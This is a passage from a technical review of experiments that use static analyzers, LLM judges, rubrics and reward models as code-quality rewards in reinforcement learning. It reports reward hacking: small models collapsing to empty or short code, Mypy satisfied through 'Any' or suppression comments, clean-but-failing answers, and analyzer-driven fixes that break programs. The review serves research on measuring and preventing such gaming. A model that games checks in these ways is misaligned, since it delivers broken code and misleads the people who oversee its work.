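In early runs on a security dataset, Yao and colleagues rewarded only the analyzer's verdict, and the model learned to produce empty code or comments. They added the test term to prevent this. Later they trained models on each half of the reward alone, which makes it possible to see what each half contributes. These are the results on the APPS+ evaluation tasks, where "working" means that the program passes every test and "clean" means that Mypy reports nothing:

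| Model | Reward | Working | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | None (before training) | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5B | Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5B | Mypy only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5B | Combined | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 3B | None (before training) | 49.9% | 14.1% | 9.8% |
| 3B | Tests only | 56.1% | 14.6% | 11.4% |
| 3B | Mypy only | 46.6% | 93.8% | 44.3% |
| 3B | Combined | 55.5% | 92.7% | 52.4% |
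| 7B | None (before training) | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| 7B | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7B | Mypy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7B | Combined | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

After training with Mypy as the only reward, the smallest model wrote code that passed Mypy for 518 of the 519 tasks. Its code worked for only 23 tasks, down from 102 before training, a decline that the reward did not measure.

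With the same reward, the 7B model's code became almost as clean, but its correctness fell by only 2.5 points. So training on an analyzer alone doesn't always destroy a model's ability to solve problems. A plausible explanation, which the percentages alone can't confirm, is that the larger model could already write a working program and add correct annotations to it, whereas the smaller one more often wrote clean code that didn't solve the task.

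Training on tests alone barely changed how often the two larger models wrote clean code, and the smallest model wrote it slightly less often afterward. The 7B model solved more tasks after training, but its clean rate went from 15.8% to 15.0%. On this measure at least, better problem-solving didn't improve code quality, so a trainer who wants type annotations has to ask for them in some way.

Models trained with the combined reward scored well on what it measured. The 7B model passed every test on 66.7% of tasks, the same as after training on tests alone, and its code was clean 92.3% of the time. The 0.5B model's solve rate was 5.6 percentage points higher than with tests alone. With 519 tasks, that gap is about two standard errors, so it could be a real benefit, but Yao and colleagues give one figure for each reward and don't show how much results vary between training runs.

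Under the combined reward, 66% of the smallest model's answers and 30% of the largest model's were clean but wrong. When a model can't solve a task, its best option under an averaged reward is to write clean code that fails, which still earns 0.5. A gated reward would have given those programs no credit for being clean.

Reinforcement learning wasn't necessary for most of the gain in clean code. Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7B model on clean reference solutions, which raised its clean rate to 86.9% but lowered the share of working programs to 52.6%. The main advantage of the combined reward over fine-tuning was therefore that more programs worked. Asking for maintainable code in the prompt raised the clean rate to 23.1%. A comparison with a separate tool that adds annotations after the model has finished would also have been useful.

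The larger problem is that the same detector supplied both the reward and the final score. A clean rate of 92.3% shows that the model learned to satisfy Mypy on new tasks. It doesn't show whether the annotations are informative, since a program full of `Any` or one that uses Mypy's suppression comment could also count as clean. Counting uses of both would have been easy and would have helped separate real fixes from hidden findings. Such narrow measurement is common in this literature. In Kadam's review, only 70 of 628 studies measured any aspect of quality beyond the one they were trying to improve.

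### One score from many analyzers

Robeyns and Aitchison trained on the broader reward described earlier, with weights of 0.2 for formatting, 0.3 for tests and 0.5 for quality, and they also asked people to judge the code. Their library of analyzers computes the quality score as 1/(1 + W), where W adds up a weight for each finding: 0.5 for information, 1 for low severity, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. For a properly formatted program that passes every test, a single finding has this effect:

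| Severity of the finding | Quality score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Information | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Low | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Medium | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| High | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Critical | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Clean code that fails every test gets 0.70, more than a correct program with one medium finding. A correct program ties with it at W = 1.5, which takes only three of the lowest-severity findings.

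The formula also penalizes the first few findings much more than later ones. The first low-severity finding lowers a program's reward by 0.25, while the tenth lowers it by less than 0.005. Training therefore gives a strong incentive to perfect a nearly clean program and almost none to tidy a very messy one, though a maintainer would probably gain more from the second. REAL's yes-or-no score has the same weakness in a more extreme form.

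The actual reward may have been less harsh. Robeyns and Aitchison call the quality reward the "average score" from their library, which sorts its checks into maintainability, security, performance and reliability. If the library applies the formula to each group and then averages the four results, one medium finding lowers the quality score only to 0.82, and the correct program wins easily with a reward of 0.91.

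Their results make this reading plausible. Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 0.766 on quality after training without the quality reward. If the formula covers all findings at once, at least 30% of its programs must have had no findings of any kind. Before training, the 3B model in REAL wrote clean code 14% of the time, even when checked with Mypy alone, though on different tasks.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, wrote the tasks, which were 200 Python problems with starter code and tests. Robeyns and Aitchison had found standard benchmarks such as APPS too simple for quality metrics to separate good solutions from bad ones. This is a reason for caution about REAL, which took its maintainability tasks from APPS.

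They trained three models with GRPO, once without the quality reward and once with it:

| Model | Quality, without | Quality, with | Tests passed, without | Tests passed, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

Quality rose in all three models by the library's own measure. Correctness rose in Qwen, hardly changed in Llama and fell by more than a quarter in OLMo, from 0.305 to 0.217. The drop in OLMo contradicts the paper's conclusion that quality improved "without any degradation in the functional correctness".

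OLMo's drop in correctness could be chance, since the dataset is small, but the GRPO formula also gives a reason to expect it. OLMo was the weakest of the three models, so it would have had the most groups in which every program failed every test and the correctness term had no influence. REAL's 0.5B model was even smaller and gained correctness under its combined reward. However, it trained on ten times as many tasks, used a different algorithm, and had tests weighted as heavily as quality.

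To check for reward hacking, Robeyns and Aitchison showed expert annotators pairs of solutions from the two versions of Qwen, in random order and without saying which was which. The annotators judged the solution from the model with the quality reward to be the better-quality one in 78.6% of 159 pairs (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%).

This is much better evidence than a rise in the library's score. A model that had learned only to add suppression comments and empty docstrings would probably not have won three comparisons in four. One of the published examples also shows some real improvement. The quality-trained model's version has type annotations and no unused import, which the analyzers reward directly, but it also drops an error handler that could never have run. Neither version has a docstring, although the library checks for missing ones.

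The result still covers less than the paper's title suggests. The annotators saw only code from Qwen, which had the largest gains of the three models on both measures. Qwen's code also passed more tests after quality training (0.690 against 0.567), so some annotators may have preferred a solution because it looked more correct. Because the library mixes maintainability with security, performance and reliability, the annotators' answers to a general question about "quality" don't show which of these they noticed. They also judged the code only by reading it, without having to change it.

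### Pylint and Ruff as rewards in 2026

Some of the 2026 experiments use a linter for a different purpose, to help models pass more tests. The Pylint reward from Ouyang and colleagues is the clearest case. They trained two 7B models with the Pylint score as the only reward and compared the results with training on tests or on other simple signals. For one of the models, DiffuCoder, the percentages of tasks solved were:

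| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Code can be extracted from the answer | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| Code parses | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| Similarity to a reference solution | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |

HumanEval and MBPP consist of short Python exercises, while LiveCodeBench consists of harder contest problems. Surprisingly, a model trained with linter rewards solves more problems than one trained with test rewards. This is partly because test rewards are sparse on hard tasks, while Pylint still gives different scores to programs that all fail the tests. Pylint also detects some bugs, such as undefined names, and its formula penalizes these most heavily.

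But the large gain on HumanEval probably has little to do with code quality. A reward that checked only whether code could be extracted from the answer raised the score from 53.9% to 65.2%. The remaining gain, to 67.1%, is about three problems out of 164. On the other two benchmarks, the Pylint reward beat the test reward by less than one percentage point. Ouyang and colleagues describe the benefits for the second model, Dream-Coder, as more limited and dependent on the benchmark.

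The scoring rule may also have helped. A task counted as solved only if three separate attempts all passed, so a reward that makes a model more consistent can raise the score even if the model can't solve any new problems.

In these runs, two 7B models trained on a linter alone did not collapse and kept writing working programs, as REAL's 7B model did when trained on Mypy alone. Ouyang and colleagues measured pass rates but not maintainability, so their results don't show whether the code became easier to maintain.

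Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) tried to make linter feedback more precise in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*. Normally a program gets a single score, so an unused import lowers the reward for the good lines too. The researchers traced each finding from the linter Ruff to the tokens that caused it and penalized those tokens. They spread the reward from tests evenly over the program, because test results can't be traced to specific tokens in the same way.

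This suits findings such as an unused import, where the fix is to delete the tokens that Ruff flags. It suits other findings less well. A missing docstring, for example, has no tokens to penalize. If a rule against unexplained numbers flagged the four 3s in the nested parcel function, the penalty would fall on them, but the fix would also require adding a line at the top of the file.

Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues' 1.5B model improved from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP. Its reward combined a term based on the Ruff linter with test results, a grammar check and a comparison of how data flows through the program. They didn't train a version without the Ruff term, and they acknowledge that such comparisons are still to be done. They also report no linter results, so Ruff's contribution to either correctness or quality is unknown.

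### When the reward favours shorter code

In *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning from Verification Feedback*, Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama3.2-1B on MBPP with rewards based on tests alone, Ruff penalties alone, or both. They used GRPO and a related method, GSPO. Training on Ruff alone could push a model towards shorter answers, which had fewer lint errors but didn't reliably pass more tests. The combined reward reduced this problem and raised the share of tasks solved by up to 13 percentage points.

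Penalties for static-analysis findings favour short code. Suppose each line has an independent 5% chance of causing a finding. A 20-line program then has a 36% chance of being clean (0.95²⁰), and a 5-line program has a 77% chance. If both fail their tests, or if the reward ignores tests, training makes the 5-line program more likely, although its lines are no better. An empty program is always clean. Under these conditions, programs shrink gradually towards trivial code, and a trainer might notice falling length long before the answers become empty.

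Robeyns and Aitchison also report that their quality reward led to shorter code on average, which they count as a benefit because it saves computation. Among programs that do the same job, the shorter one may well be easier to maintain. But the average doesn't show why the code got shorter. The model may have stopped repeating itself or dropped the handling of unusual inputs, or GRPO's division by length may have favoured short answers among those with positive advantages.

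Skopin and Kotelnikov recommend tracking answer length, the severity of the remaining Ruff findings and the types of runtime error, as well as the pass rate. This advice is sensible and easy to follow. For example, if programs get shorter while more of them fail because a required function is missing, the linter term is probably rewarding the model for leaving code out.

### Small models and short programs

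Apart from the old Codex, every model in these experiments has 7 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than the leading coding models. Only REAL directly compares model sizes. Training on Mypy alone lowered the share of working programs by 15.2 percentage points at 0.5B, 3.3 at 3B and 2.5 at 7B. If the trend continues, collapse to useless code is mainly a problem for weak models, and adding a test term to the reward largely solves it.

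A more capable model can keep its programs working, but that wouldn't make an analyzer safe to use as its reward. The model also has more ways to remove a finding without fixing anything, such as choosing `Any` or splitting a function at an arbitrary point. The tests would still pass and the analyzer would report nothing, so the reward would be the same as for a real fix. Whether larger models learn to do this under a Mypy, Pylint or Ruff reward is an open question that experiments of this size can't settle.

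The programs are also short. The average APPS+ solution is 152 tokens long, perhaps 15 or 20 lines, and MBPP exercises are usually shorter. Programs this short have no second file that could contain duplicated code and no existing conventions to follow. A model trained on them can learn to annotate its functions and delete unused imports, but not to reuse a helper function that somebody else wrote. Robeyns and Aitchison came closer to real maintenance by giving their models starter code to edit. However, the reward still depended on the finished program's test results and static-analysis findings, so it didn't measure whether the edit had made later changes easier.

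## Controlled re-evaluation with measures the training did not use

Most experiments that trained with analyzer rewards and measured code quality used the same tool for the reward and the final score, as REAL did with Mypy. A good score from that tool doesn't show whether docstrings explain the code or only repeat the function's name.

Telling these cases apart requires a held-out measure of quality, meaning one that was not used in training or in selecting the code. A second linter with its own docstring rule would be a poor choice because it would miss the same problems as the first. Human readers are a better choice, but only 17% of the studies in Kadam's review used any human evaluation.

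*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested four ways of giving a static analyzer's reports to a model. They raised the share of programs that worked and had no analyzer findings by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. These programs were often still insecure, so scoring them with the same analyzer that guided the model overstated the benefit.

### Kadam's models, budgets and baseline

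Kadam followed the review with an experiment on four models from 2025 and 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, and two versions of Google's Gemma 4 with 31 and 26 billion parameters. Kadam trained only the Gemma models further, in three separate ways. The first was fine-tuning on solutions that passed their tests and had no findings. The second was DPO on pairs of passing solutions, favouring the one with fewer findings. The third was GRPO with a reward for passing tests and having no findings.

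A fair comparison gives each technique the same number of attempts. A method that calls the model four times and keeps the best result will usually beat a single attempt, even if the method adds nothing else. Kadam therefore compared each technique with best-of-n at the same number of calls (1, 4, 8 or 16). In best-of-4, the ranking rule discards programs that fail the example tests in the prompt, then keeps the remaining program with the lowest weighted count of findings from Pylint and two security tools. The trained models also got four calls and the same ranking rule, so a difference from this baseline comes from the training.

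Kadam counted maintainability findings with SonarQube, which also imports the reports of the three tools, so this count is not held out. Cognitive complexity is held out, because neither the ranking rule nor the rewards used it. The 1-to-5 scores that Claude Opus 5.5 gave as an LLM judge and the human ratings are also held out.

### What GRPO added

These are the results for the two Gemma models. The last column is the margin of error for a difference from best-of-4 (half the width of a 95% interval):

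| Measure | Gemma 4 | One sample | Best-of-4 | GRPO, then best-of-4 | Analyzer loop | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings per 1,000 lines | 31B | 26.52 | 19.23 | 12.93 | 10.19 | ±2.17 |
| Findings per 1,000 lines | 26B | 28.89 | 20.65 | 13.96 | 10.80 | ±2.10 |
| Cognitive complexity | 31B | 9.83 | 8.86 | 8.39 | 9.01 | ±0.92 |
| Cognitive complexity | 26B | 9.69 | 9.91 | 9.37 | 9.44 | ±0.68 |
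| Judge's score | 31B | 3.74 | 4.48 | 4.51 | 3.94 | ±0.11 |
| Judge's score | 26B | 3.96 | 4.27 | 4.44 | 3.84 | ±0.06 |

GRPO left 6.30 fewer findings per thousand lines than best-of-4 on the larger model and 6.69 fewer on the smaller one, a reduction of about a third, or roughly one finding per 150 lines. Compared with a single sample, the reductions are 13.59 and 14.93. Without the best-of-4 baseline, the training's contribution would have looked more than twice as large as it was.

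The held-out measures moved much less. Complexity fell by about 5% on both models, which is within the margin of error. The judge's score hardly changed on the larger model and rose by 0.17 on the smaller one. Fine-tuning and DPO had no clear effect on complexity either. On the smaller model, the judge scored one of them slightly above the baseline and the other slightly below. Each training method was indistinguishable from best-of-4 in seven of its eight comparisons, which included two security benchmarks that run tests and attacks against the code.

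The training may still have made the code slightly better, though by far less than a one-third drop in findings would suggest. On the larger model, the interval for GRPO's effect on complexity runs from a 16% reduction to a 5% increase. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also scored GRPO's code above the baseline on one of the two models.

Kadam's results are more encouraging about using analyzers to choose between samples. Best-of-4 raised the judge's score over a single sample on all four models, by 0.31 to 0.74 points, although the ranking rule never used the judge. This fits the earlier calculation, in which even a weak proxy was worth using on a few programs. But some of the gain may come from discarding programs that failed the example tests, since a judge may also give lower scores to code that doesn't work.

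Findings kept falling as the number of samples, n, rose, but on both Gemma models the share of programs that passed the hidden tests of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, also fell. One possible reason is that a program can rank higher by leaving out an unusual case, if the example tests don't cover that case and the shorter code has fewer findings. The programs chosen by best-of-4 were 2% to 13% shorter than single samples.

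GRPO itself did not make the models write trivial code. On HumanEval+, the larger model's single-sample pass rate fell from 96.06% to 88.34%. The smaller model's rose from 89.16% to 92.85%, an increase within the margin of error. On programming contests held after July 1, 2026, which none of the models could have seen in training, neither model's pass rate clearly changed.

### Analyzer feedback loops

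In an analyzer feedback loop, a model writes a program, reads the analyzer's findings and revises the program. The model's parameters don't change. Kadam's version shows the model up to three findings per round, with security findings first, and keeps a revision if it passes the example tests and has fewer findings.

The loop removed more findings than any other technique. It left about half as many as best-of-4 on all four models, and did the same on nine further models. The judge scored the loop's code higher than a single sample on three models, so the feedback usually helped, but scored it below best-of-4 on all four, by 0.17 to 0.54 points. The second judge agreed with the best-of-4 comparison on three of the four. Complexity was clearly lower on one model, clearly higher on another, and about the same on the other two.

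The nested parcel function suggests why. A loop can fix all four of the function's assumed Pylint findings and stop while the handling fee is still written out four times. Best-of-4 samples three more programs, any of which the model may have structured better from the start.

Kadam modelled the loop on one by Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*. They had GPT-4o, now an old model, write Python for 470 tasks and revise each program up to ten times using findings from Pylint and Bandit, a security analyzer. Their fitness score is

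f = −(sum of the findings' weights) if the program passes every test, and −∞ otherwise

A Pylint finding has a weight of 3 and a security finding has a weight of 10 to 30, so one severe vulnerability counts as much as ten missing docstrings. The loop keeps a revision if its fitness is at least as high as the current program's. With every finding included in the prompt, the results were:

| Share of programs | Before | After |
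|---|---|---|
| With a convention finding | 84.21% | 12.28% |
| With a refactor finding | 15.35% | 2.85% |
| With a warning | 54.61% | 10.75% |
| With a security finding | 44.74% | 14.25% |
| Passing all tests | 38.16% | 47.81% |

Blyth and colleagues use Pylint's convention findings to measure readability and its refactor findings to measure maintainability. But they also used Pylint to guide the revisions, so the first three rows mainly show that GPT-4o can fix the issues Pylint reports. For example, it fixed 89% of missing function docstrings, but that figure doesn't show whether the docstrings explain anything.

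The rise in the pass rate is also less informative than it looks, because the loop never replaces a passing program with a failing one, so the pass rate on those tests can't go down. When a program failed, the model also saw details of the errors, which probably explains more of the gain than the linter does. About 62% of the programs failed their tests at the start. When both the old and new versions fail, the loop keeps the one with the lower total weight of findings, so the gate doesn't protect against deleting code in those cases.

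One of their published examples shows how a revision can satisfy the analyzer and break the program. The function counts the rows in a database table whose name the caller supplies. Bandit flagged the function for building its query by joining pieces of text, which can let an attacker insert commands. GPT-4o replaced the table name with a `?` and passed the name in separately, and Blyth and colleagues count the warning as resolved. But SQLite, which the example uses, accepts a `?` in place of a value but not a table name, so the new query always fails. The function catches the error and prints a message. Only a test that counts the rows of a real table would expose the fault.

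Kadam's experiment is a stricter check of such gates, because its loop saw only the example tests while the final score used hidden ones. With Claude Opus 5.5 and the larger Gemma model, the loop's pass rate on HumanEval+ was almost 8 points lower than best-of-4's. This gap did not appear on the recent contests. Kadam gives two explanations that can't be separated using the data. The models may have seen HumanEval+ problems in training, or, because they already pass about 96% of the tasks, their scores may have had little room to rise and much more room to fall.

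*LLMLOOP* (2026) prompts the model to fix findings from the analyzer PMD only after a Java program passes its tests or the budget for fixing test failures runs out. It then has the model generate more tests, which may catch some of the damage caused by the PMD fixes.

### Fixes that satisfied the analyzer but not the reviewers

Some findings are false alarms, and acting on them makes the code worse. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a Java class with a private field that SonarQube reported as unused. The rule's documented fix was to delete the field, which would have broken the program. A later version of SonarQube treats the case as an exception. A programmer who knows what the field is for can ignore the warning.

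Models seem less inclined to ignore warnings. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, some tasks asked for a server that other computers could reach, and the analyzer flagged the setting that makes this possible. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions put the task ahead of the warnings. Without the setting, a server can appear to work on the programmer's machine and fail only after deployment. This case concerns security, but a model that obeys every warning would make the same mistake with a maintainability rule.

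Kadam cites a user study in which reviewers rejected 55.11% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL, another analyzer. The study tested CORE, a tool from *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?* (2023), which uses one language model to write fixes and a second to score them before a developer sees them. According to the paper, the second model is needed because a revision can pass the analyzer and still include unintended changes or alter what the program does. The second model is instructed to give a score of 0 to any patch with changes that are unnecessary and unrelated to the warning. Blyth and colleagues report that this scoring step reduced false positives by 25.8%. The rejection rate is for revisions by GPT-3.5, so a current model would probably do better, but the analyzer would still miss an unrelated change that broke none of its rules.

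Kadam also cites a case reported in *From Metrics to Improvement*, a 2026 paper by Islam, Soveizi and colleagues about feedback for research software. An effectively empty output had a Maintainability Index of 100% and no code smells. This is unsurprising, since the index's penalties for length and volume shrink as the code gets shorter. Running the program would expose the problem immediately, but tests would catch an unintended change in CORE's revisions only if they covered the behaviour it altered.

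### Asking for quality in the prompt

The easiest alternative to a quality reward is an instruction to write maintainable code. Kadam found that, with one call per task, such an instruction increased maintainability findings on all four models, by 3.99 to 7.11 per thousand lines. The programs were also 9% to 14% longer. Cognitive complexity barely changed. Where Claude Opus 5.5 scored the code higher, the second judge did not confirm the higher scores.

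On the larger Gemma model, one sample without the instruction left 26.52 findings per thousand lines. Best-of-4 left 19.23 without the instruction and 24.73 with it, so the ranking rule produced the improvement and the instruction reduced it. The instruction appears to work only when best-of-4 with it is compared with one sample without it.

The test gave prompting little room to show an effect, because every prompt already included the benchmark's own quality requirement, such as a naming rule or a length limit, and a general request may add little to a specific one. Kadam's review cites a 2025 experiment by Khojah and colleagues in which telling the model to act as a developer who follows maintainability best practices reduced Pylint findings and complexity but also slightly reduced correctness. Giving the model examples to imitate raised correctness but increased the number of findings.

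Kadam then ran 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma model. Only one clearly beat best-of-n on the main measure of what it was meant to improve, while 22 did clearly worse. Chance alone would produce about two clear wins. For maintainability, however, the main measure was the Pylint score, which favors best-of-n because best-of-n's ranking rule uses Pylint findings. Complexity and judge scores are a fairer test of the maintainability techniques.

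### What the human ratings add

Some of Kadam's evidence supports the use of analyzer counts. Kadam rated 440 of the programs for readability and maintainability on a scale from 1 to 5, without seeing which model or technique had produced them or what the tools had reported. The ratings had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the number of maintainability findings, so programs with more findings generally got lower ratings. This correlation is far stronger than most of those described earlier between metrics and readers' ratings, and Kadam takes it as evidence that the automated measures track human judgement.

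There are reasons to somewhat discount the correlation between Kadam's ratings and the analyzer's. Another rater, an engineer at the same company, scored 383 of the same programs, and the two people's ratings correlated at only 0.66, so Kadam agreed more closely with the analyzer than with another person. The person who chose the analyzers may look for the same faults that the analyzers detect. Program length may also explain part of the correlation.

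As with complexity and maintenance cost, even a real correlation across programs doesn't mean that removing findings improves a program. The analyzer loop halved the findings, but people rated its code 0.14 points lower than the best-of-4 code. The margin of error is about 0.26, so the true difference could be anywhere from 0.40 points worse to 0.12 points better.

The human ratings also don't confirm that the loop makes code worse. All the techniques scored within 0.19 points of best-of-4, and no difference exceeded the margin of error. The difference for GRPO was +0.07, which is compatible with a gain of a third of a point. The 440 programs included 110 from each model, so if Kadam spread them evenly over the techniques, only about 20 came from each training method, too few to detect a small improvement.

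### Limits of the study

Kadam is the preprint's only author, and Kadam's employer, Cerby, paid for the work. The second rater and the three other engineers who rated 114 of the programs are all Kadam's colleagues. Kadam promises to release the code and per-task results for the public benchmarks, which would let outsiders repeat the analysis.

Claude Opus 5.5 screened the titles and abstracts of 6,942 records for the review, decided most of the full-text cases and extracted the results. Kadam, the author, then checked its decisions. An independent coder who checked samples agreed with 91.4% of the screening decisions and 80.1% of the full-text ones. Kadam overturned none of the screening decisions, which suggests that the author's check caught fewer errors than a second coder would have. These errors affect the review's counts of studies and effects, but not the experiment's measurements.

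Claude Opus 5.5 was both the main judge and one of the models under test. It may prefer its own code, but this can't explain the GRPO results, where all the code came from Gemma. The second judge's scores correlated with the main judge's at 0.72, but this doesn't show that either judge is a valid measure of readability.

Two choices in the scoring could matter more. Kadam measured maintainability on every program, including those that failed their tests, and a broken program can look simple because it leaves out part of the task. The budgets also matched calls but not tokens, and the loops often stopped early, using about 60% of their calls on average. The analyzer loop may therefore have used less computation than best-of-4.

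The GRPO result comes from one reward and two models, and the maintainability scores come mostly from short Python tasks. The human raters judged finished programs by reading them and did not have to change any.

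## Tests of language-model judges, reward models and rubrics as quality rewards

A linter can't tell whether a docstring explains anything, but a language model can read the docstring alongside the code. A trainer can get a quality score from such a model in three main ways: prompting it to grade the code (an LLM judge), training it on pairs of better and worse code (a reward model), or having it check the code against a written list of criteria (a rubric).

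### Three ways to get a number

A prompted judge needs no extra training. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used prompts that told the model to act as a software engineer, listed criteria such as naming and structure, and asked for a score from 0 to 20 with a short reason. The reply has a fixed format, so a program can extract the score and use it as the quality term in a reward.

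A reward model learns from pairs of programs in which one is labelled as better. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, trained reward models for code with the standard loss for such pairs:

L = −ln σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Each r is the model's score for one program, and σ converts the difference into the probability that the first program is better. Suppose the model gives the named-constants version of the parcel function a score of 1.2 and the nested version 0.2. The difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push harder to change them. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the loss the same, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Such an offset doesn't matter in GRPO either, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Themis adds two loss terms, which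 keep the model able to generate the better program and discourage extreme scores.

A rubric splits the judgement into smaller questions. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Its rubrics contain blockers, which are requirements that a maintainer would insist on before accepting a change, and other items that only affect the score. A simple version of the scoring rule is

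s = b × (sum of the weights of the satisfied items) / (sum of all the weights)

where b is 1 if the change passes every blocker and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the shop wants to add an overnight service to the version with named constants. The blockers require that the old prices stay the same, the overnight prices are right, and only the shipping module and its tests change. Patch A adds one entry to the table of rates. Patch B adds a separate branch for overnight parcels and copies the pricing formula into it.

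| Item | Weight | Grader | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pricing formula appears only once | 4 | Language model | yes | no |
| The new test fails on the old code | 3 | Test run | yes | yes |
| New names match what they hold | 2 | Language model | yes | yes |
| The project's style checks pass | 1 | Linter | yes | yes |
| Score | | | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A third patch that also reformatted the billing module would fail a blocker and score 0. If the language model missed the copied formula, Patch B would score 1.0 and tie with Patch A. The rubric item with the most weight therefore needs the most reliable grader.

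### What a model can detect and a linter can't

Unlike a linter, a language model can detect when a function's name doesn't match its code. A judge usually has the task description too, which often shows whether the name or the code is wrong.

Lu and colleagues give an example of code that fits poorly with its repository. The task is to send every warning in a C++ project through one new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds a prefix and prints to the standard error stream. For warnings with several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line through the new function and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same, so an output test would pass. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. One of the task's blockers rejects this code, which has much the same problem as the repeated handling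 fee.

However, the maintainers had to write that criterion. FrontierCode's language-model grader checks the change against a written instruction, so much of its information about the project comes from whoever wrote it. A judge asked only for "good style" would have to infer the project's conventions from whatever code the trainer gave it.

### Agreement with human readability ratings

Ouédraogo and colleagues' benchmark, CoReEval, compares ten language models with people on 656 code snippets from three existing data sets. With general prompts, the results were:

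| Language | Snippets | Correlation with human ratings | Called readable by people | Called readable by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 421 | 0.25 | 48.9% | 68.1% |
| Python | 118 | 0.02 | 55.1% | 70.9% |
| CUDA (code for graphics chips) | 117 | 0.00 | 16.2% | 49.4% |

If scores and ratings are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.25 means that the judge picks the more readable of two snippets 58% of the time. In Python it would do so 51% of the time. An older readability model by Scalabrino and colleagues, which uses features of the text, reached a correlation of 0.31 on the Java code. Individual human raters also do better than the judges did, typically correlating at about 0.5 with the average rating, according to *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*.

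These results probably understate what a good judge can do today. The correlations cover all ten models tested together, six of which had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the strongest were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. The gap between languages is also hard to interpret, because all the Python and CUDA snippets came from one data set while the Java ones came from three. Human ratings of the Python code varied little, with only 1.7% of snippets rated unreadable, which would lower any correlation. But the CUDA ratings varied widely, and the judges did no better on CUDA code.

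The judges' leniency matters less, since GRPO only compares programs within a group. *Personalization of Code Readability Evaluation Based on LLM Using Collaborative Filtering* (2024) tested a correction for this kind of error, using GPT-3.5 as the judge and nine people's ratings of 200 snippets. Adjusting the judge's scores to a particular developer brought them closer to that developer's ratings. Even a randomly chosen adjustment helped, which suggests that part of the error was a general offset. Correcting that offset would help someone reading the scores, but GRPO training mainly depends on ranking the programs correctly.

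More detailed prompts had mixed effects. *From Metrics to Models* (2026), a short account of the CoReEval results, reports that prompts with developers' own criteria raised the share of explanations that mentioned the structure of Java tests from 15% to 94%, but also made the scores more variable. Ouédraogo and colleagues report better agreement with people in some settings, such as test code. However, a judge can mention structure in its explanation without measuring it any better.

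*An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) combined several judging strategies in an ensemble called SWE-Judge. On four data sets of code, patches and written summaries, its correlation with human scores was 5.9% to 183.8% higher than that of competing measures. Those percentages depend heavily on how weak each competitor was, and agreement with human scores on whether a patch is acceptable doesn't show that the ensemble can rank two working programs by readability.

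A more direct test is to make a program less readable on purpose and check whether its score falls. *Back to the Future* (2026) uses this test, in Java and Python, and 1,100 human-rated snippets to evaluate a readability scorer built from language-model features. Both versions of each program do the same job, so the scorer can't succeed just by recognising an easier task.

### Reward models trained on merged changes

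Some early preference data for code came from language models instead of people. Paul and colleagues cite CodeUltraFeedback (Weyssow and colleagues, 2024) as an example of learning from such synthetic feedback. A reward model trained on a judge's preferences can also learn the judge's biases.

The Themis reward models learn many of their preferences from human edits to code. Paul and colleagues collected single-file changes from GitHub, used classifiers to sort them by purpose, and had several language models remove changes with mixed or unclear aims. In each remaining pair, the code after the change counts as better. Their benchmark has about 8,900 pairs covering five criteria, and 1,499 of those pairs test readability and maintainability. On these 1,499, the largest Themis model, with 32 billion parameters, got 87.59% right, compared with 75.45% for the best earlier reward model and 50%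 for guessing.

That is far better than the 58% implied by CoReEval's Java correlation, but the tasks differ. The Themis pairs are deliberate improvements, filtered to have one clear purpose, whereas CoReEval includes snippets that readers found about equally good. Themis also labels the changed version as better because the project accepted the change. No panel of readers compared the versions, and some style changes only suit one project's taste.

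The training pairs came from the same kind of search, but from earlier dates and different repositories. Part of Themis's lead may therefore come from having learned what an accepted GitHub edit looks like. For example, if edited code tended to be longer, a reward model could do well by favouring length.

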